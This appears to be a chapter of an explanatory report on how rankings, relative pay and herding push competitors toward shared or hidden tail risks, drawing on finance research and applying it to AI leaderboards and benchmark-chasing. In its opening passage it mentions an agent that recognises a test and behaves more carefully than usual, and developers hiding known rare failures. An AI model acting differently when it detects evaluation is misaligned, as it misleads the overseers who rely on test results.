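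Foster and Young distinguish con artists, who know that they have no skill, from managers who wrongly believe they have it. Both cause investors the same losses. In AI, concealment is deliberate when a developer leaves a known rare failure out of its published results, or when an agent recognises a test and behaves more carefully than usual. But a risky policy can also spread without anyone knowing. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an agent, 19 of them careful and one with the risky policy, and deploys whichever scores highest on the 300-task test. The risky version wins 74% of the time, compared with 5% if the developer chose at random. Punishment can deter a developer from hiding a known flaw, but it can only encourage the developer to search harder for an unknown one.

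This accidental selection doesn't require a ranking. If the developer deployed any version that scored above 280, the risky one would still pass 74% of the time and the careful ones would always fail. Deliberate hiding doesn't require a ranking either. Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* that someone who shares in the gains but not the losses, and whom others judge only by past performance, has an incentive to hide the risk of very bad outcomes. Finding an untested rare failure in a top-ranked agent is therefore weak evidence that the ranking caused it.

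Absolute scores can have a floor too. On a benchmark that marks each task as pass or fail, an agent that deletes a customer's database loses the same mark as one that makes a typing error. In the example, a score that counted the full loss would fall to about −4,700 after one failure, while a ranking would still show only last place.

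## When ranked competitors take the same risks

A fund manager who hides the risk of a rare, large loss will find the loss easier to explain to investors if every other fund loses money on the same day. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, connected hidden tail risk with herding in this way. Rajan argued that during a boom, managers more readily accept the small chance of an abrupt fall in prices because they know that many of their peers have accepted it too.

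Suppose a strategy adds 2 percentage points to a fund's return in nine years out of ten and subtracts 30 in the tenth, for an average loss of 1.2 points a year. A manager who follows it alone finishes 30 points behind the others in a bad year, and investors will probably leave. If all the other managers follow it, a manager who joins them has no risk of falling behind, while one who refuses trails by 2 points in every ordinary year. The chance that the next five years are all ordinary is 59%, so the cautious manager may lose the job before the crash comes. Rajan thought that resisting the trend took "a very brave investment manager with infinitely patient investors".

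Herding can also make the disaster more likely. When many managers buy the same assets, they push prices above what the assets are worth, which makes a sudden fall more likely. The fall then causes more selling. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, describe how a failing bank lowers the price of its assets by selling them quickly, which weakens other banks that hold the same assets and may force them to sell too. AI models have no market price, so this part of the argument applies to them only loosely. The closest parallel is probably deliberate attack, since an attacker gains more from finding a flaw that five models share than one in a single model.

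Rajan expected young, unproven managers to take more tail risk and established ones to herd more. A young fund gains many new investors from a few good years and has little business to lose. An established manager usually loses the job only after doing much worse than the benchmark (a standard portfolio that investors use for comparison), and so stays close to it. A manager can also do both, by copying peers where investors can see and adding hidden risks elsewhere.

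Competitors can share a risk that does not show in their everyday results. Rajan gives the example of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its government debt and investments that had seemed unrelated suddenly moved together. A low correlation between competitors' results in normal times is therefore weak evidence that they would fail separately in a crisis.

### Relative pay as a reason to copy

Albuquerque, Cabral and Guedes (2018), in *Incentive Pay and Systemic Risk*, built a model in which herding follows from the way firms pay their managers. It has two firms, whose shareholders are indifferent to risk and whose managers dislike it. Each manager can invest in a common project, whose returns are correlated with those of the rival's common project, or in a project of the firm's own, whose returns are independent. All the projects have the same average return and a variance of 1. The pay of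 firm i's manager is

w_i = k_i + a_i r_i − b_i r_j

where k_i is a fixed salary, r_i is the firm's own return and r_j is the rival's.

Suppose a_i is 1 and b_i is 0.8, so the manager's pay is the firm's own return minus 0.8 times the rival's. The rival has put everything into the common project, which earns the same return, c, for both firms. The common and independent projects' returns each have a variance of 1. If the manager also chooses the common project, pay varies with c − 0.8c = 0.2c, which has a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. If the manager chooses the independent project, pay has a variance of 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. A manager paid only for the firm's own return would face a variance of 1 either way and would have no reason to copy the rival.

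The managers in the model value their pay at its average minus half its variance. In the simple case, this manager would therefore join the rival even if the common project earned up to 0.8 less on average, which is a large reduction given that each project's return has a standard deviation of 1.

Managers in the full model can divide the firm's money between the two projects. The share that manager i puts into the common one is

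x_i = ½(1 + ψ p_i x_j)

where ψ is the correlation between the firms' common projects, p_i is b_i/a_i, and x_j is the rival's share. Without relative pay, p_i is zero and the manager splits the money equally, which is ordinary diversification. With relative pay, the manager puts more into the common project, and the more the rival has there, the more the manager adds.

If ψ is 1 and both contracts have p = 0.8, each manager puts 83% into the common project. Compared with pay based only on the firm's own return, the variance of each manager's pay falls from 0.5 to 0.07. The variance of each firm's return rises from 0.5 to 0.72, because the firm is less diversified, and the correlation between the two returns rises from 0.5 to 0.96. The probability of a combined return at least 5 units below average rises from 1 in 45,000 to about 1 in 670. Albuquerque and colleagues note the irony that the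 managers create this extra risk for the industry by trying to reduce their own.

Shareholders choose the contract, and this kind saves them money because a manager who dislikes risk will accept lower average pay if it is steadier. The model's equations give the following outcomes when each firm chooses the contract that is best for itself.

| Correlation between the common projects | Share each manager puts into the common project | Correlation between the firms' returns | The same correlation without relative pay |
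|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

Relative pay matters a great deal when the common projects are nearly identical, because a manager can then remove most of the risk from their pay by copying the rival. It has little effect when the projects are only loosely related.

Albuquerque and colleagues also tried other assumptions. Shareholders who dislike risk use less relative pay, but only those who dislike it very strongly use none. Investors who own shares in both firms use more relative pay, because one manager's move into the common project also makes the other manager's pay steadier and therefore cheaper. If managers' effort matters more in the independent projects, the bias towards common ones shrinks.

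### Borrowing and limits on pay

Relative pay also encourages managers to borrow. Let μ be a project's average return above the cost of borrowing. If both firms use the same contract, each manager's debt per dollar of the shareholders' money is

(μ/a) · (2 − ψp)/(1 − ψp) − 1.

When μ/a is 0.6, the manager borrows 20 cents per dollar without relative pay and 80 cents if ψp is 0.5. The manager puts all the extra money into the common project, because relative pay cancels part of that project's risk but none of the independent project's. Shareholders respond to borrowing by tying pay more closely to relative performance, which leads to more investment in the common project. Albuquerque and colleagues prove this last step only for weakly correlated common projects, but their numerical calculations show the same effect at higher correlations.

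After the 2008 financial crisis, several governments limited bankers' pay in the hope of reducing risk. The European Union limited variable pay to 100% of fixed pay, with some exceptions. In the model, shareholders can undo such limits. If a regulator forces them to halve a, the weight on the firm's own return, they also halve b, the weight on the rival's. The ratio of b to a, p, doesn't change, so managers still invest in the same projects but work less hard. If managers can borrow, the limit can make matters worse. They borrow more because their pay is less sensitive to the firm's return, and shareholders cut b by less than a, so p rises. A cap on total pay has similar effects.

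A limit on borrowing works better. Shareholders respond by raising a and b in proportion, which leaves the mix of projects unchanged, but less money is at stake, so the industry's risk falls. A limit on b alone reduces herding if the firms don't borrow. If they do, it lowers the common project's share of investment, but the total amount invested in that project could rise or fall.

### Protecting a reputation

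Managers may also copy one another to protect their reputations. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about how employers judge them can ignore their own valuable information and imitate others. In the paper's model, smart managers receive useful information about an investment and the rest receive noise, but nobody knows who is smart, including the managers themselves. One manager decides first, and a second sees that decision before deciding. Employers later judge both managers by what they chose and how the investment turned out.

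Suppose that half of all managers are smart. A smart manager's information is right 80% of the time and other managers' is right 50% of the time, so the average manager's is right 65% of the time. The investment starts with a 60% chance of success. The first manager gets good news and invests, and then the second gets bad news. The two pieces of news are equally reliable, so they cancel out and the second manager still sees a 60% chance of success. Employers will put the chance that a manager is smart at 62% if the manager's information seems to have been right and 29% if it seems to have been wrong. Investing is more likely to look right, so the second manager invests despite the bad news. If success earns 1 and failure loses 2, the second investment loses 0.2 on average, and an owner who knew both pieces of news would have refused it.

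Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required smart managers to make some of the same mistakes, so that an error shared with a peer would look less like stupidity. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that this requirement depends on one assumption. In a symmetric case like the example, it applies only if the investment starts with exactly a 50% chance of success. At 60%, the second manager copies the first even though their information is independent. Shared mistakes strengthen the incentive but are not necessary for it. They also found that herding is certain to begin if enough managers decide one after another, whatever the starting chance.

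AI developers may face similar pressure when they choose between training methods without knowing which will work. A research director whose method fails can defend the choice more easily if the leading laboratories used the same method.

### Failing together and being rescued

In *Too many to fail* (2007), Acharya and Yorulmazer derive another reason for banks to take the same risks from how regulators handle failures. When one bank fails, a healthy bank can buy it, and the failed bank's owners get no help. When many fail, the regulator finds it cheaper to rescue some or all of them. The companion paper *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (2007) explains why. Each failure puts more assets up for sale and leaves fewer banks with money to buy them, so prices fall until the assets would go to buyers who cannot use them well.

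If each of two banks fails 10% of the time and the regulator rescues them only when both fail, each bank has a 1% chance of rescue when their failures are independent. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%. A bank can therefore make a rescue ten times as likely without becoming more likely to fail. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that this incentive is stronger for small banks than for large ones, whose size already makes a rescue likely.

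The regulator would do better to promise never to rescue banks that fail together, but the promise isn't believable, because once the banks have failed, rescuing them is the regulator's best choice. Acharya and Yorulmazer later proposed lending money to the surviving banks so that they can buy the failed ones, an idea Jackson and Pernoud (2025) discuss in *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks*. A bank then gains by surviving when others fail, so it has a reason to invest differently from them. In Jackson and Pernoud's own model, banks that owe one another money have reason to hold similar investments even without the prospect of rescue, because a bank gains most from being solvent when its debtors are also solvent and can pay.

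AI developers would have a similar incentive only if failing together hurt each of them less than failing alone, for example because regulators would be more lenient or because customers would stay if every alternative had failed too.

The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model would copy one another to protect their reputations even if nobody compared their results, and the banks would herd in the hope of rescue even if each cared only about its own profit. So when competitors in a ranked industry all take the same risk, the ranking may not have contributed.

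### Leaders copy and laggards differ

In a contest for a single prize, the incentive to copy depends on who is ahead. If two competitors' results have correlation ρ, the formula for the chance of winning becomes

P(1 wins) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) ).

The new term, 2ρσ₁σ₂, is the luck the two share, which can't change who wins. The chances below are for a leader one unit ahead on average, with both standard deviations equal to 1.

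| Correlation | Leader wins | Laggard wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Both competitors would give up a good deal of average performance to get the correlation they want. Starting from independent results, the leader could sacrifice 0.55 units to raise the correlation to 0.8 and still win 76% of the time. Starting from a correlation of 0.8, the laggard could sacrifice 1.24 units to make its results independent and still win 6% of the time. Two equal competitors each win half the time at any correlation.

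A leader may take a gamble it would otherwise avoid because the laggard has taken it. Suppose the leader can play safe and get its average result for certain, while the laggard gambles with a standard deviation of 1. The leader then wins 84% of the time. If the leader takes the same kind of gamble, the variance of the gap between them is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their gambles. This is less than the variance of 1 when only the laggard gambles, provided ρ is above one half. At a correlation of 0.8, gambling too raises the leader's chance of winning to 94%, so both competitors end up sharing a risk that only the laggard wanted. Nieken and Sliwka (2010) likewise found in *Risk-taking tournaments* that whether contestants take risks depends heavily on how correlated the gambles are and on the size of the lead.

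A competitor who is behind would rather take a risk that the leader can't copy. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models this conflict as a long research race between two firms. In every round, each firm chooses one of two research paths and may move up one step. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, while firms on different paths have independent results. A firm that is far enough ahead has more to lose from being caught than to gain from a longer lead, so it wants to take the same path as its rival, while the rival wants to take the other one. When both paths are equally promising, each firm chooses at random with equal odds so that its rival can't predict its choice.

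If one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more than half the time and the laggard less than half. The laggard accepts a lower chance of success to be different, so on average it falls further behind the leader. If one path is much better, both firms take it. A clearly superior method can therefore lead competitors to make the same choice even when the laggard would prefer to differ.

Cabral warned that the result depends heavily on having only two competitors. In a two-boat sailing race, the leader can stay ahead by copying the other boat's moves, but with many boats, copying one may let another get past. Imperial College London's business school, where Jan-Michael Ross and Dmitry Sharapov studied imitation in the America's Cup, adds that copying may not suit a leader whose absolute performance matters.

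With more competitors, the number of prizes matters. Suppose that ten contestants have the same average and standard deviation, and that any two have results with a correlation of 0.8. Each comes first 10% of the time and last 10% of the time. If one of them makes its results independent of the rest, it comes first about 31% of the time and also last about 31% of the time. It should do so if only the winner gets a prize, but not if everyone except the last does. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* sets the threshold at one half, as it does for variability. A contestant should reduce its correlation with the others when fewer than half win and increase it when more than half do.

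### Which case leaderboards resemble

Under linear relative pay, a manager gains as much by finishing 10 points ahead of a rival as they lose by finishing 10 points behind. A manager who dislikes risk therefore wants a small gap and copies the rival. A manager indifferent to risk cares only about the average gap, so has no reason to copy when the projects have the same average return. Albuquerque and colleagues note that when relative pay rewards managers for beating their peers but doesn't punish them for falling behind, some managers choose to act differently from their peers instead. Risk aversion, linear relative pay and an existing lead encourage managers to copy each other, while a single prize and being behind encourage them to differ.

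A public leaderboard resembles the contest for a single prize more than the linear contract, at least near the top, because first place attracts far more attention than fourth. Ranking should then push most challengers towards methods unlike the leader's, while the leader has reason to copy whatever its closest challenger tries. This prediction is almost the opposite of the one Albuquerque and colleagues make for bank managers. For a developer in the middle of the table, the incentive depends on its customers. If they will consider any model close to the best, the developer would lose more customers by being much worse than it would gain by being slightly better, so the safe choice is to use the methods everyone else uses.

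These incentives apply only to results that evaluators score. If a test never reveals a certain rare failure, the ranking gives developers no reason to seek or avoid sharing that failure with competitors, so whether they share it depends on other factors, such as cost. Two competitors could build very different products on the same training data because it is cheap, and both products could inherit the same flaw from it. Their scores could be almost uncorrelated until the flaw made both products fail.

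## Experiments and field data on people, funds and banks

In theory, prizes for rank should lead competitors who are behind to gamble, and those who are ahead to play safe or copy their rivals. Experimenters can test this by controlling who sees a ranking and how large the prize is for a high rank.

### Rankings with and without prizes

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran such experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. In the main experiment, participants decided eight times how to split their money between a risky asset and a risk-free one. Some learned nothing about how others were doing and were paid only according to their own final wealth. Others were paid the same way but saw an anonymous league table after each round. The rest were paid according to their final ranking.

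An earlier version, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), gives effect sizes for 204 professionals and the 432 students. Participants played in groups of six. The risky asset returned 3.6% a round on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%, while the risk-free asset returned 1.5%. Participants could borrow to invest up to twice their wealth. When pay depended on rank, the experimenters pooled the group's final wealth and gave the top three a half, a third and a sixth of it, in order of rank. The other three got nothing.

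| | No ranking | Ranking without prizes | Ranking with prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals: average share of wealth in the risky asset | 88% | 104% | 111% |
| Students: average share of wealth in the risky asset | 74% | 77% | 105% |
| Professionals: change for each place lower | −2.8 points | +5.7 points | +7.8 points |
| Students: change for each place lower | +1.0 points | +1.6 points | +10.5 points |

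The league table raised professionals' average investment in the risky asset by 16 percentage points, even though a high place paid nothing. Most of the increase came from people in the lower half. Those in the bottom three places invested between 116% and 120% of their wealth, about 30 points more than people in the same positions who couldn't see the ranking. For them, the standard deviation of a round's return rose from about 14% to about 19%. Theory predicts this extra risk-taking by people who are behind. Professionals in first place invested 95% with or without the league table.

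Lower-ranked students took much more risk when their rank affected their pay. In the two columns of results where it did not, the change in risk for each place lower in the ranking was too small to distinguish from chance.

Kirchler and colleagues concluded that prizes added little to the effect of the ranking on professionals, but their estimate is imprecise. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from a 12-point reduction to a 21-point increase, so prizes could have had a substantial effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

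The professionals cared more than the students about being the best at what they did, rating its importance at 5.6 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the students. Professionals who rated it one point higher invested about 10 points more in the risky asset, while students' ratings did not predict their investments. Kirchler and colleagues could not tell whether finance attracts competitive people or makes them competitive. If AI researchers care about rank in the same way, a leaderboard could change their behaviour even if it brought no customers.

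The extra risk wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the risky asset earned more on average. Comparing people at different ranks also doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because low-ranked participants had usually just lost money, and losses made participants take more risk even when they saw no ranking. The researchers adjusted for past returns, but randomly assigning ranks would separate the two effects more reliably.

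In *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020) assigned ranks at random in an online experiment with 805 professionals in the United States. They gave each member of a group of six a different starting wealth, from $54 down to $31.50 in steps of $4.50. Each then chose between a certain $2.25 and a gamble with the same average payoff, which had a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. Professionals who were behind gambled more. Previous experiments suggest that people take less risk when they have less money, so their lower starting wealth should have made them gamble less.

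In some versions, the professionals invested for real clients, who had put in their own money and agreed in writing to cover any losses. The professionals still took more risk when they were behind. Tentative evidence suggests the effect was weaker when they received a flat fee that didn't depend on the client's return.

The gamble usually brought a modest gain and sometimes a larger loss. Someone already in last place could lose $18 without dropping in rank, so a loss could lower a participant's rank only so far, as in a contest where competitors can hide disasters. However, participants knew the odds, and the loss was far from rare, with a 25% chance.

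An experiment by Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler (2014) bears more directly on tail risk. According to Kirchler and colleagues, student investors chose among assets that differed mainly in the shape of their risk. Those who were behind mostly chose a small chance of a large gain, and those ahead mostly chose a small chance of a large loss. This fits the prediction that a leading contestant will accept a small risk of disaster in return for slightly better results the rest of the time. It also suggests that an evaluator worried about tail risk should look at competitors near the top of a ranking as well as those at the bottom.

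### Leaders, laggards and shared luck

Nieken and Sliwka tested whether people care if they share a risk with a rival, which those experiments did not. In their contest, two people each chose a safe or a risky option without seeing the other's choice. Their model allows for any correlation between the two risky results and for one contestant to have a lead.

In theory, the leader has reason to gamble alongside the laggard only if the two gambles are strongly correlated. Participants in Nieken and Sliwka's experiment mostly chose as the researchers' model predicted. People can therefore take correlation into account, at least in a simple game with one rival and known odds. The results give less reason to expect the same of an AI developer that can only guess which weaknesses its system shares with others.

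Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2022) ranked participants by luck, a test of financial knowledge or a task that required effort, then asked them to invest. People with lower ranks took more risk. Krull and colleagues cite Nieken and Sliwka's results among earlier evidence of this pattern.

People also gamble when it can't help them. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) designed contests in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive contest, fewer than one in ten participants began with that strategy. Participants with fewer rivals took less risk. Eriksen and Kvaloy suspected that people associate winning with taking risks because most of the winners they remember took risks. A model in which every contestant calculates the best response may therefore understate how much risk a crowded ranking encourages.

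Evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. In *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017) studied a natural experiment with professional teams and did not find the predicted risk-taking by teams that were behind.

### A race between two imaginary companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which two participants played companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

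A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

Over nine rounds, the expected length of the game, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each would earn on average 61 units with a 10% maximum, 27 with a 60% maximum and 7 with a 90% maximum.

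Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often at the 90% maximum than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants chose it 56% of the time at both levels. They also expected how often people chose Unsafe to vary with their willingness to accept riskier gambles in a separate task, but found no clear relationship.

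The experimenters added the 10% risk level after seeing how the first participants behaved. Participants at that level chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from the other levels was only just statistically significant at the usual threshold. The experimenters also recruited for each level at different times, and the groups differed. For instance, South Africans made up 69% of participants at the 10% level and 23% at the 60% level. Differences between the groups, rather than the risk, could therefore explain some of the difference in behaviour.

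The better-known findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest was that participants tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simplest model that included the rival's last move, the coefficient on that move was 0.863 (standard error 0.123), so the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A participant who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. In the fullest model, the coefficient was 0.607 when the participant's own last move had been Safe, making the odds 1.8 times as high.

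The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. In the simplest model, participants who were ahead were slightly *more* likely to choose Unsafe, but this was not significant at the 5% level. The predicted effect was significant in only one of the four models that included race position, and there it depended on what both players had just done. That model's coefficients give the following changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step a participant is ahead.

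| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −7% |
| Only the participant chose Unsafe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

After two Safe moves, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, as the study's title suggests. After their own Unsafe move, participants who were behind were less likely to choose Unsafe again. One possible reason is that some people choose Unsafe more often throughout, which tends to put them ahead because Unsafe is faster.

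The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance gives even less support. It allows each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, which may absorb some of the rivals' influence on each other. The coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282, the coefficient for race position is −0.286, and neither is significant at the 5% level.

Fernández Domingos and Han caution that a player's move depends on the whole history of the race, so the analysis doesn't establish that one move caused the next. No participants developed the technology alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a dangerous AI product can harm its users and the public.

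### Mutual funds

The stakes in these experiments were very small. The professionals in the 2016 version of Kirchler and colleagues' study earned €54 on average, although a few earned several hundred. Fund managers have bonuses and careers at stake, but nobody assigns their ranks at random.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) treated each calendar year as a contest among mutual funds. Brown and Starks explained the reasoning in *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, published in strategy+business. Investors move money into the best-performing funds faster than they withdraw it from the worst, and funds earn a percentage of the money they manage. A manager who is in the bottom half in July, and so on course for no bonus, has little to lose by taking more risk.

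A study of 334 growth-oriented funds from 1980 to 1991 compared the variability of each fund's returns in the first and second parts of each year. Funds that were below the median at mid-year were more likely than the others to show a large increase in risk. The pattern was stronger in the last years of the sample, when the financial press was paying more attention to rankings.

The study used monthly returns, which give only about six observations per half-year. An estimate of standard deviation from six independent, normally distributed returns has a standard error of roughly 32%, compared with about 6% for 125 daily returns. Busse (2001) repeated the test with daily returns and no longer found that losers raised their risk more than winners. Busse attributed the original result to a bias in monthly estimates that arises when a fund's return on one day is correlated with its return on the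 next. If that correlation is 0.1, for example, monthly returns vary about 10% more than they would if daily returns were uncorrelated, even though the manager has not increased risk.

Even when risk is measured better, fund managers can seem to be gambling when they haven't traded at all. For example, funds that hold small companies may all fall behind in the spring, and the shares they hold may then become more volatile in the autumn.

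*Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers* (Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino, 2026) uses data on what 18,583 European share funds were paid for between 2000 and 2010. Of these, 1,182 charged a fee for beating a risky benchmark, usually a share index. This is relative performance evaluation but not a ranking, since every fund can beat the index in a good year.

Such a fee works like an option, because the fund shares in gains above the benchmark but not in shortfalls below it. Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino used option pricing to calculate how much an extra dollar of return would add to each fund's fee. The average was 8.5 cents, or $184,000 for each extra percentage point of return. They also estimated how much good performance would add to a fund's income in later years, when it would have more money to manage.

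Funds with a stronger immediate incentive later took more risk relative to their benchmark, but only if they had little future income at stake. In those funds, a rise of one standard deviation in the immediate incentive was followed by a modest rise of 0.065 standard deviations in the part of the fund's volatility unrelated to its benchmark. In funds with more future income at stake, the rise was only 0.005 standard deviations. Funds with fees for beating a benchmark were also no riskier to begin with than other funds.

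The extra risk came from investments that moved independently of the benchmark, rather than simply from more exposure to the whole market. This differs from the herding in Albuquerque and colleagues' model, but it fits their point that managers may choose to differ when falling behind isn't punished. Many funds could still have bought the same shares outside the index, so this doesn't prove that they took different risks from one another.

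Causality is uncertain here too, because a fund and its investors choose the fee. The option calculation also uses the fund's volatility and its correlation with the benchmark, so the measure of incentives already contains information about risk. Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino looked at later changes in risk and compared the funds with similar ones in the same country that charged no performance fee, which makes some other explanations less likely. They found no clear effect on returns, and so no evidence that the extra risk helped or harmed investors.

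### Pay gaps and systemic risk

Studies of individual funds can show whether managers take more risk, but not whether firms across an industry become more likely to fail together. Nguyen, Suardi and Zhao (2025), in *Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk*, examined the second question with data on American financial firms from 1992 to 2021. They measured the gap between each chief executive's pay and that of the second-highest-paid chief executive among similar-sized firms in the same industry. A wide gap is like a large prize, because an executive who does well may be able to move to a better-paid job or demand a rise.

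Their measure of systemic risk is ΔCoVaR, which Adrian and Brunnermeier introduced in 2016. It is based on value at risk, the loss that a firm or a market exceeds only in the worst few per cent of periods. If the financial system's value at risk is a loss of 4% when a bank is having an ordinary week, and 7% when the bank is having one of its worst weeks, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 3 percentage points. ΔCoVaR measures how closely the bank's bad weeks coincide with the system's, but it doesn't distinguish between a bank that causes the trouble, one that suffers from it and one that holds the same investments.

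Firms with wider pay gaps had higher systemic risk, as measured by ΔCoVaR. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with an increase equal to 36% of the average ΔCoVaR when calculated from the worst 5% of outcomes, and 49% when calculated from the worst 1%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute 30% to 50% of the effect to activities that make firms' results more correlated. For the 36% figure, that share equals 11% to 18% of the average ΔCoVaR. Firms with wider pay gaps also had greater individual risk, including more volatile share prices and a higher risk of a crash.

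This is the most direct field evidence that competition for high pay could produce correlated tail risk, but the link between pay gaps and systemic risk could have other causes. In a boom, pay at the most successful banks may rise sharply while many banks expand into the same profitable business. The pay gap and the shared risk would then grow together even if neither affected the other. Comparing banks within the same year would remove the effects of a boom that affects them all equally, but not the effects of differences in how quickly each bank was changing its business.

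The 30–50% estimate needs even stronger assumptions. To divide an effect between channels, a researcher has to assume that nothing else influences both the correlated activities and systemic risk. An aggressive board, for example, might give a bank an unusual pay structure, lead it to invest in fashionable markets and leave it vulnerable in a crisis.

There is also some overlap between the proposed channel and the outcome. If returns are normally distributed, the size of a bank's ΔCoVaR is

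ΔCoVaR = z · ρ · σ

where ρ is the correlation between the bank's returns and the system's, σ is the standard deviation of the system's returns, and z is 1.645 for the worst 5% of outcomes. With σ held constant, a 36% increase in ΔCoVaR means a 36% increase in the correlation, say from 0.5 to 0.68. Nguyen and colleagues include the correlation of a firm's share returns with the industry's among their signs of correlated activity. A link between that and ΔCoVaR is therefore partly built into the measure. The other signs are a greater reliance on income from sources other than interest and a smaller reserve of capital. A smaller reserve makes a bank more fragile, but it does not by itself mean that the bank has copied its peers.

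The result is also hard to square with the theory of contests. Competitors chasing a single large prize should prefer risks that their rivals don't share, and an executive with a wide pay gap is by definition paid much less than the top earners. Perhaps boards judge executives against the industry average, which would encourage imitation, or perhaps the easiest way for a bank to take more risk is to join a boom. We can't tell from the pay gap which of these is happening.

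A more convincing test would follow banks whose pay gap changed for reasons unrelated to their own business, such as the sudden death of a highly paid chief executive at a rival. If those banks then moved into the same investments as their peers, and similar banks with unchanged pay gaps did not, that would greatly strengthen the case that competition for pay causes correlated risk.

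## Game models of competition on AI leaderboards

AI developers face choices with no close parallel at a fund or a bank. They can spend money on raising a test score or improving the model itself, and they decide which abilities to improve. Since 2024, several researchers have studied these choices with games, mathematical descriptions of players whose rewards depend on one another's decisions. The usual solution to a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Competition makes AI models more alike in some of these games but not in others, mostly because the games describe different kinds of competition.

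### Buying points on a benchmark

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study developers who can pay for higher scores. Each developer has a model of fixed quality θ, which the developers know but the leaderboard's organiser doesn't. A developer can put effort e into training its model for the particular test, for example on practice questions in the same format. This benchmark-chasing raises the score without making the model better in general. A developer's payoff is

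R_rank − c(e)

where R_rank is the reward for its place and c(e) is the cost of the effort. Extra effort adds less and less to the score, and a weaker model finds it no easier to catch up at high scores than at low ones.

Suppose model A would score 70 without special training and model B would score 68. Each extra point costs $1 million, first place is worth $10 million, second place is worth nothing, and ties go to A, the better model. If neither developer spends anything, B's developer can take first place for slightly over $2 million and come out almost $8 million ahead. A's developer then spends enough to retake the lead, and the two keep outspending each other until A reaches 78. To beat that, B's developer would have to spend more than the prize is worth, so it gives up and spends nothing. A would then win without the $8 million its developer is spending, so A's developer cuts its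 spending to zero, and B's developer can again take first place for slightly over $2 million.

Chen and colleagues prove that if developers settle on fixed levels of effort, none of them puts any effort into the test and the ranking is correct. The developer in last place gets the same reward however much effort it makes, so it makes none. The developer above it can then stay ahead without any effort, and so on up to the top. But this outcome is stable only if, at every rank, overtaking the model directly above takes at least as much effort as the move is worth. If overtaking takes less effort than that at any rank, there is no equilibrium.

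The gaps between rewards therefore determine where the pressure to overtake is strongest. If only first place pays, the pressure is at the top of the table. If the top three places pay equally, it is between third and fourth. If five models are each 2 points apart and each point still costs $1 million, overtaking the next model costs at least $2 million, so nobody has a reason to do it when rewards drop by only $1.5 million from each place to the next. Chen and colleagues sometimes write that flat rewards or small reward gaps cause the instability, but their theorem shows the opposite. Small gaps between *scores* cause it, because they make overtaking cheap. Scores bunch together on old tests that every leading model nearly masters, and on new tests that every model does badly on.

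A model can overtake another on a leaderboard with very little extra training. Chen and colleagues gave five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 extra training for Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. From the resulting curves, they estimated that 18 more training steps, or 144 practice examples, would be enough to change the order of two of the models. They didn't measure the value of a leaderboard position, but even a small reward would justify so little training.

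Their result that a stable ranking is a correct one covers only developers who each settle on one level of effort. It doesn't extend to developers who vary their spending at random so that rivals can't predict it. In one equilibrium of the example with A and B, each developer spends nothing 20% of the time and otherwise aims for a score between 70 and 78, with all scores in that range equally likely. Together they spend $8 million on average to compete for $10 million, and the weaker model wins 48% of the time.

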